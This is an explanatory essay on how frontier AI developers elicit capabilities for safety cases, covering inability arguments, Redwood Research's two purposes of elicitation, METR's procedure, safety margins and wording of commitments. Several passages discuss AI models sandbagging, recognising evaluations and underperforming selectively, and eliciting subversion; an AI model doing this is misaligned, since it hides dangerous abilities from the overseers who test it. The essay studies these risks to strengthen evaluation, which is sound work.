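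The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its harness, memory and tools. Elicitation that is adequate for the language model alone may be far too weak once these are added. The case also didn't specify when it would expire. Google DeepMind assumes in its model card that if a model is below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will also be below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve several of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. They want the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

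A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reworks Google DeepMind's argument and lists its defeaters, or reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. Many of them "would be fatal for an inability argument alone". One is that a model could recognise the test and change its behaviour. Another is that both of the case's inability claims depend on the same proxy evaluation method. If each test had an independent 10% chance of missing an ability the model has, the chance that both miss would be 1%. A shared flaw, such as the model underperforming whenever it recognises a test, could raise that to as much as 10%. The reworked case relies mainly on control and other safeguards, and the paper argues that there is good reason to drop the inability part.

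### Attackers and the model itself

The elicitation step in the hacking example compares testers with attackers. That comparison leaves out the possibility that the model behaves differently in real use from how it behaves in the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI.)

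Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building a harness or training it. The developer has a red team stand in for the attackers and must show, mainly by comparing labour and skill, that the team is at least as capable. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The red team can't match the whole open-source AI community, but both it and the terrorists can use the methods that community publishes. The comparison holds only for a fixed set of conditions, so the developer has to repeat the test as tools and training methods improve. The developer also has to keep the model secure, or it will have no way to respond if a later test gives a worse result.

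The developer whose model scored 38% on suite T would struggle to make this argument, because a determined customer could easily do more to elicit the model's capabilities than the developer's testers did.

Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously the model might act if something in real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Here the developer has no attackers to compare its testers with. It has to consider why the model might underperform in the test, and the claims it must defend depend on the elicitation method it uses.

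If the developer prompts a helpful-only model, it first has to list the plausible ways the model could underperform. Redwood Research mentions sandbagging, a remaining aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would do instead of finding the best solution. The developer then has to argue that helpful-only training removed most of these problems. That is fairly easy for an aversion to harm, which would probably also show up during the training. Sandbagging is harder to rule out because a model could restrict it to a few important tests. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely, such as evidence that the model can't work out how to do it, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy problems while solving hard ones.

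If the developer instead trains the model on the dangerous task, it has three claims to defend:

- Any underperformance that would occur in the test also occurs on the training examples.
- The training penalises it.
- The penalty removes it.

A developer with only ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the others. The model could still underperform on one of the five test tasks, and the training would never affect that behaviour. Training on human demonstrations can also fail to reveal what a model can do. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training a model to copy the humans could therefore make it worse at these tasks.

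Redwood Research thought that the models available when it wrote weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but that is less safe to assume now. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A model that can recognise tests is closer to being able to fail them selectively, though recognising a test isn't the same as failing it on purpose.

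A protocol could require both kinds of work, for example by specifying a helpful-only model, a period of training and a large red team. But running it wouldn't establish how skilled the attackers are or whether the model sandbagged. The developer has to address those questions in a separate argument and revise it when the facts change.

### Declared assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose making developers put such claims in writing. Any regulation based on evaluations should, in their view, require a developer to publish the assumptions behind its tests and justify them, and outside experts should review the justifications. For an existing model they list three:

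- The developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task by another route.
- The testers elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

How thorough elicitation must be depends on the danger. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the assumption if its testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model and the ability to train it. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities, and it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

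They list seven more assumptions for developers that use today's results to predict future models. One is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. Another is that the gap between the two will be large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice in time. These assumptions matter whenever a safety case also covers models built before the next round of tests, as Google DeepMind's model card does.

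Under this proposal, the developer that scored 38% would have to publish and defend a claim such as "One attempt without tools, on a model that refuses some requests, is enough to reveal what our users could get from it." Few experts would accept that. The developer could still publish its score, but Barnett and Thiergart think it shouldn't draw conclusions about the model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

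The penalty is the difficult part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. They want development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions, and for high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present. If they are right, the penalty would probably stop much of frontier AI development, so the proposal goes far beyond a disclosure rule. A regulator could adopt the declaration and the expert review with a milder consequence, such as requiring safeguards whenever a developer can't justify an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart would presumably find that too weak for systems that may be dangerous even to build.

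### Whether tests can set an upper limit

A deeper objection, which would undermine inability arguments altogether, is that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this claim in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model that fails. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new harness, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

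The example is a good reason to distrust the 5% score, but it doesn't prove that testers can never find a model's limits. A tester with the better harness would have seen 71% and would not have claimed that the model lacked the capability.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves make an exception for misuse. They write that evaluations can in principle assess it if the testers are better than potential attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous abilities. That would give an upper bound on what those attackers can do, which is the kind of bound Redwood Research has in mind when it ties capability evaluations to a "particular deployment setting". The objection is to the stronger conclusion that no harness, training or prompt could get the model to do the dangerous thing, and an inability argument for a hosted product doesn't need to show that.

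A safety case that relies on testers' advantages over attackers does need limits on use. Once anyone can download the weights, attackers are on much the same footing as the testers and can keep working for years. The developer must therefore prevent theft of the weights, so its argument depends on a safeguard and no longer rests on the model's inability alone. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current evaluations meet their condition, even for hosted models. They consider it extremely likely that testers overlook important kinds of attack or fail to elicit the model's full capabilities.

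A safety margin helps only if the developer has already done serious elicitation. With a 50% cutoff, the original CyberSecEval 2 result would have left a margin of 45 points, and Project Naptime would have eliminated it on the first attempt. A margin can reasonably cover the improvements still possible after a strong test.

The objection is much harder to answer for models that might act on their own. No human attacker sets the level that testers have to beat, and a model might use abilities that nobody thought to look for. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model could pick up a missing skill while working on a task. A developer can still make a convincing inability argument for a very weak model, since a system that can't follow simple instructions couldn't take over a data centre. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

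The objection therefore defeats claims that a model could never do something under any circumstances, along with most inability arguments about capable autonomous models. A claim about specified attackers, access and time can still hold, provided the testers did better than those attackers would. Running a named protocol doesn't by itself show that the testers met this condition.

### OpenAI's safety cases

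On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the guidelines call for a written safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

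The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* says OpenAI's training guidelines are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. They don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block a run. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists worst-case stress tests among the other measures. He thinks completing the whole list would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

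In November, OpenAI described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it now uses safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, from research through internal use to public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

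None of these requirements sets a standard for capability elicitation, such as a minimum token budget or a comparison with likely attackers. They mainly concern how a model tends to behave and whether safeguards would contain it. The same is true of the outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in November, which it described as complementing its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess, including that "strong evaluations and red teaming" don't elicit subversion. Assessing that claim requires elicitation, but of the model's willingness to work against its developer rather than its ability to hack or make weapons.

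This emphasis makes sense for cybersecurity, because OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol meet its Critical threshold. It therefore can't argue that they lack the ability and has to rely on control and alignment. But OpenAI also determined that Sol does not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that inability claim is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. The Preparedness Framework's wording on elicitation is more relevant to that claim than anything in the new safety-case requirements.

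OpenAI has since proposed an industry-wide rule that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate when a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base those levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A tester can't improve a perplexity score by adding tools or allowing more attempts, so there is less room to dispute whether the tester tried hard enough. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The other evaluations would therefore have to detect differences in what a skilled user can get models with the same perplexity to do, and those differences could be large.

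## How much elicitation is enough

If nobody can write a workable stopping rule for elicitation, a developer can fairly argue that its duty ends with the named protocol. Evaluators, regulators and companies have suggested several standards that go further than the protocol without requiring everything possible. A developer could have to:

- run the protocol and correct the defects it knows of
- match the skill, money and time of the people likely to misuse the model
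- use state-of-the-art methods
- continue until further effort stops paying, then add a safety margin.

A commitment can combine these, and the best-known published procedure, METR's, does.

### Correcting known defects

Under the mildest standard, the developer runs the named protocol, reads the failed runs and fixes whatever kept the model from using its capabilities. The developer that scored 38% on suite T would have to use a helpful-only version of the model and raise the length limit, which would bring the score to 54%. It wouldn't have to build a better harness or allow more attempts.

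METR requires repairs like these as one step in a longer procedure. It suggests counting a model's bad habit, such as giving up with most of the budget unused, as a defect if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, in the same direction.

An outsider can check this work from the transcripts. METR proposes that a third party confirm that every failed run has a summary of what went wrong. The reviewer would also confirm that no failure was spurious, and that the testers either hadn't encountered the problem in practice or had already done the required work on it.

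Some defects leave no obvious trace in a transcript. METR's *Resources*, an overview of its 2024 material, warns that testers can still underestimate a model if an easily fixable limitation doesn't show up as a specific failure. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 is probably an example. Someone reading those runs would have seen the model play puzzle games badly, with no error message to suggest that a different harness would add 36 points.

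### Matching the likely misuser

A developer can instead describe who might misuse the model and make sure its testers elicit at least as much capability from it as those people could. The EU's Code of Practice includes this standard, and the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain versions of it. UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their technical skill at applying elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers) and their access to computing power.

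Testers have to match all of these, because an attacker can be weak in one and strong in another. Karnofsky's example of a malicious actor has perhaps $50,000 and no deep expertise. AISI's hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit averaged about $10 each, so $50,000 would pay for about 5,000 of them. A team of experts could easily be more skilled than this person and still test the model with far less computing power. The comparison also goes out of date because, as AISI points out, budgets that are prohibitive now become affordable as tokens get cheaper.

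In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks as of October 2025 against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework gives reasons to believe that the company's elicitation is comprehensive enough to match that of potential threat actors. For full marks, a company has to explain why its methods put an upper bound on what those actors could get from the model, with details such as the computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

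| Score for matching threat actors | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

OpenAI ranked first because it described several elicitation strategies knowledgeably. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that they had to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no figures. The five lowest-ranked companies showed no awareness of the issue in their frameworks.

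Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written frameworks rather than their tests, and they acknowledge that a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its framework. A company that scored 0% could still be eliciting its models well. Anthropic and xAI have replaced their frameworks since the rating.

An outsider can check whether a developer has met this standard by comparing the resources of the attacker it describes with the staff time, tokens and tools it reports using. A better check is to give an independent team the attacker's resources and see whether the team beats the developer's score. Neither check helps if the description of the attacker is wrong, and the developer usually writes that description. It is also unclear how the standard applies to a model that might cause harm on its own, since there is no attacker to match.

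### Using the state of the art

The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice also require evaluations to reflect the state of the art. This standard stays current without anyone amending the commitment. If researchers publish a much better harness in September, a developer testing in October has to consider it. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

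Outsiders can compare the developer's methods with published ones, and can rerun a published technique if they have access to the model. But the best methods may not be public. When METR released basic agents with its guidelines, it expected the large developers to have significantly better ones. An outsider who relies on published methods could therefore approve a harness that the developer's engineers would consider primitive.

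"State of the art" describes the quality of a method but not how much of it to use. A developer could run the best available harness with too few tokens and get a low score, so a commitment that uses this standard needs a separate rule for when to stop.

### Stopping when effort no longer pays

A developer can look for that stopping point by increasing the effort until the score levels off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget rises. It also wants evaluators to report how scores change with the budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. This makes the standard fairly easy to check, because a reader who sees a score still climbing at the end of the test knows that the developer stopped too early, whatever it says about likely attackers.

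A plateau applies only to the model and methods tested. The early plateau in hacking scores, for instance, didn't last, and AISI found that newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. So the developer has to look for the plateau again with each new model.

Testers can also miss rare successes. If a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the score stays flat at zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a statistical rule that ends repeated runs once the estimate is precise and stable, but is more cautious when success is rare. If the estimated success rate is under 1%, the software by default multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether it is narrow enough to stop, and makes the stability requirement five times as strict. A test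 with almost no successes therefore runs longer than one with almost no failures, which makes sense if the successes are dangerous.

Repeated testing may not be enough for the rarest harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, for any cap on the number of trials, some harms are too rare for a clean result to be informative evidence of safety. If a model produces a harmful result once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 1,000 independent attempts will see no harmful results about 90% of the time. The paper recommends relying on other kinds of evidence in such cases instead of building larger benchmarks.

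That argument assumes roughly independent attempts at a fixed success rate, but the purpose of better elicitation is to raise that rate. An attacker who finds a prompt that works one time in ten no longer needs thousands of attempts. The paper calls the effect of adaptive elicitation on rare harms the most important open question about its results. A developer that has stopped learning anything from more attempts may still learn a lot from a better method, so a stopping rule should cover both.

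### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR published version 0.1 of its elicitation guidelines and example protocol, mainly for testing whether a model can act autonomously. METR wanted a procedure that a small team could complete in about a month, for under $2 million by one of its figures. The procedure combines parts of several of these standards.

The team first divides its tasks into a practice set and a test set. It trains the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and gives it the best available harness. If it has several versions of the model or harness, it uses the one that scores highest. The team does all of this on the practice tasks so that it doesn't tailor the model to the test.

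The team then reads the failed practice runs, sorts the causes into the spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs described earlier, and works through them in order of importance. Under METR's stopping rule, the team can stop once it has fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major cause. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, it can stop after dealing with the five most important causes. This rule depends on which causes of failure the team has dealt with, while AISI's approach depends on the score.

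Next comes the final test, in which the team still corrects spurious failures but lets real ones stand. METR lists several warning signs to look for in the results:

- If the model does much better on practice tasks than on test tasks, the team may have tailored its methods too closely to the practice set.
- If the model fails even fairly easy tasks, something may be wrong with the elicitation.
- If the total score falls significantly after the team excludes or repeats runs, that is evidence of gaming.

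METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already familiar, to check that the result is reasonable.

METR sets the token budget for each task to at least twice what a human would cost. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours at, say, $100 an hour, the minimum is $4,000, enough for about 400 of AISI's $10 hacking runs. This rule has held up much better than a fixed token limit would have, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall. METR chose twice the human cost rather than, say, 20 times partly because agents in 2024 rarely made good use of much larger budgets.

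The protocol turns the results into a single number. It groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, with each level covering tasks up to four times as long as those in the level below. The team adds up the average success rates for the levels to get L, and converts it into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's examples is a model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two. Its L is 3.34 and its H is about 1.7 hours. If better elicitation added 20 percentage points on the fourth and fifth levels, L would rise to 3.74 and H would nearly double to about 3 hours. An improvement this modest therefore matters a lot if a commitment sets its cutoff in hours.

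Finally, the team adjusts the score for what further elicitation or training might add before the next test. METR had only rough estimates of the size of this adjustment and did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds. It did say that a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, which it defined as a risk above 0.1%.

The general standard behind these steps is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the result. Because the improvement has to be predictable, METR doesn't expect testers to rule out that another team might try 100 ideas and find one that works very well. It considers a month of work without much improvement to be moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat the score, and METR would later compare the model's actual performance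 with the projection.

METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it warned that finding and fixing failures by hand could take a lot of labour. METR (2026) has since announced a new set of tasks and a move to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. It left out some of the oldest models because they would have needed significant changes to the harness. METR's recent time horizons also use a fixed success rate, such as 50%, whereas the 2024 score added up success rates across levels. These changes do not establish how many weeks a developer should spend on a harness.

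### A margin that decides the outcome

Suppose a developer has promised to deploy a model only if its score on a suite of 100 tasks, plus a safety margin, is below 50%. The developer doubles its total elicitation effort in each round and stops when two rounds in a row each raise the score by less than 3 percentage points.

| Round | Total effort (staff-days) | Score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
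| 1 | 2 | 20% | |
| 2 | 4 | 29% | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 34% | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 36% | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 37% | 1 |

The developer stops after the fifth round with a score of 37%. With a margin of 10 points, the adjusted score is 47% and the developer can deploy. With a margin of 15 points, it is 52% and the developer can't. Stopping a round earlier would have given 46% or 51%, so the choice of margin affected the decision but the last 16 days of work didn't.

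The results in the table can't justify either margin. The gains are roughly halving, and if that continues, the score will level off near 38%. Even if every further doubling added a full point, the developer would need 13 more doublings to reach 50%, or about 8,000 times the effort. On this evidence, a margin of a point or two looks sufficient.

But these figures measure only the return on more work of the same kind, and a new harness could produce very different scores. Either margin would have covered the 8 points METR gained by improving its GPT-4 agents in 2024, but neither would have covered the 36 points gained by changing the harness for GPT-6 Astra. The right margin therefore depends partly on how good the developer's harness was to begin with.

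Sampling error also takes up some of the margin. If the 100 tasks are a random sample and the model tries each once, a score of 37% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5 points either way, which alone would use up nearly all of a 10-point margin. Using four times as many tasks would halve the interval. It would also make the stopping rule more reliable, because with only 100 tasks a true gain of 5 points can easily look like a gain of 2.

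METR treats this kind of error separately. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun the tasks until the interval excludes it or treat the model as over the threshold. The calculation must correct for early stopping, because a developer that repeats a test until it gets a favourable result will clear too many models by luck.

The best justification for the rest of the margin would be a record of past errors. Suppose the developer compares its score for each of five earlier models with the highest score anyone achieved before the next scheduled test. The later scores were 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points higher. A margin of 10 would have covered three of the five models, and a margin of 15 would have covered them all. This supports the larger margin, although five models are a small sample and a new model might be easier to improve. METR's proposed comparison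 of projected and actual performance would produce such a record.

The time until the next test also matters, because a developer that tests every three months needs to allow for fewer new methods than one that tests once a year. The consequences of a mistake matter too. If a wrong clearance could contribute to a catastrophe and a wrong alarm would delay a product by a month, the developer should choose a margin that rarely fails, even if it causes several unnecessary delays.

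The developer should fix the margin before it sees the score. Once it knows the model scored 37%, it also knows that a margin of 12 points allows deployment and a margin of 13 doesn't. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about capability thresholds. It recommends that the parties agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, when a dispute does much less harm than at the end. It also recommends defining the threshold clearly enough that experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

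A large margin can also replace some of the testing. If the developer had stopped after the first round and added 30 points to the model's score of 20%, the total of 50% would have prevented deployment, the same outcome as five rounds with a margin of 15 points. METR's guidelines are similarly meant to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without requiring testers to do all of it. For a weak model that scores 3% in the first round, a quick test with a generous margin is a sensible way to save money. A developer whose model is closer to the cutoff has a reason to pay for more elicitation, because better evidence could justify a smaller margin.

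### Wording the commitment

Much of the disagreement between the protocol-only and fair-assessment readings comes from details that a drafter could have settled. These invented clauses settle those details for suite T. The first draft requires nothing beyond the protocol, and the second makes the protocol a minimum.

| Issue | Protocol as the whole duty | Protocol as a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Status of suite T | "This commitment requires no testing beyond suite T." | "Suite T is a minimum. A score below the cutoff is not enough if other evidence indicates that the model has the dangerous ability." |
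| Elicitation | "One attempt per task, without tools, on the release version." | "Testers will match the attackers described in Annex A and continue until two successive doublings of effort each add under 3 points. The developer will then add 15 points to the score." |
| Retesting | "This protocol expires after 12 months." | "The developer will test again every six months, after any major change to the harness or reasoning time, and whenever an outside team reports a score at least 5 points higher." |
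| Disclosure | "The developer will publish the version, settings and score." | "The developer will also publish the effort and score for every round, including discarded runs." |
| Doubt | "The recorded score decides." | "An independent reviewer decides whether the testing met this standard. Until the reviewer is satisfied, the model counts as over the cutoff." |

The developer that scored 38% complied with the first draft and fell well short of the second, so either draft would settle its case. The first draft is weaker, but its wording makes that clear, so a reader who wants a stronger one can object before anyone relies on it.

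The elicitation clause needs the most care in the second draft. A rule about attackers suits a misuse threshold, but a threshold for autonomous behaviour needs the rule about diminishing returns, with a justified margin. If the clause sets a minimum budget, the drafter should consider expressing it as a multiple of the cost of human labour, as METR did.

Existing frameworks are often weak on retesting. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on how often they commit to repeating their evaluations, and seven received 10% or less. OpenAI scored 0%, although it came first for matching attackers. Anthropic scored 100% for combining a fixed interval with a trigger based on training compute. Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. The evaluation suite also needs a review date, and Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating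 its useful life when designing it.

The drafter should also decide what happens if the developer wants to replace the test. A new test may well be better, and METR expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and develop more thorough evaluations. But it warned that a company under pressure could design the new test to get the result it wanted. One solution is to let the old result stand until independent experts approve the replacement.

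Disclosure lets outsiders judge the elicitation effort without repeating it. The score for each round shows whether the model was still improving, and a list of discarded runs would expose a developer that chose its harness to score below the cutoff. Some details could help attackers, so a developer may have good reason to show the full record only to a reviewer. METR describes three ways to verify elicitation, each requiring more trust in the developer than the one before. Outside evaluators can do all the work themselves, or they can check the developer's report. If they do neither, the developer can publicly state that it did its best, and the public has to hope that a whistleblower will speak up if it didn't.

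The clause about doubt may matter most in practice, because results near a cutoff will often be unclear. An independent reviewer is useful only if the developer can't overrule or rewrite the findings, and none of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues rated committed the developer not to interfere with them. The default for unresolved doubt also matters. If it favours the developer, the developer benefits from gathering little evidence. If it counts against the developer, as in METR's rule for confidence intervals, some harmless models will wait longer for release, but the developer will have a reason to pay for extra testing that could clear them.
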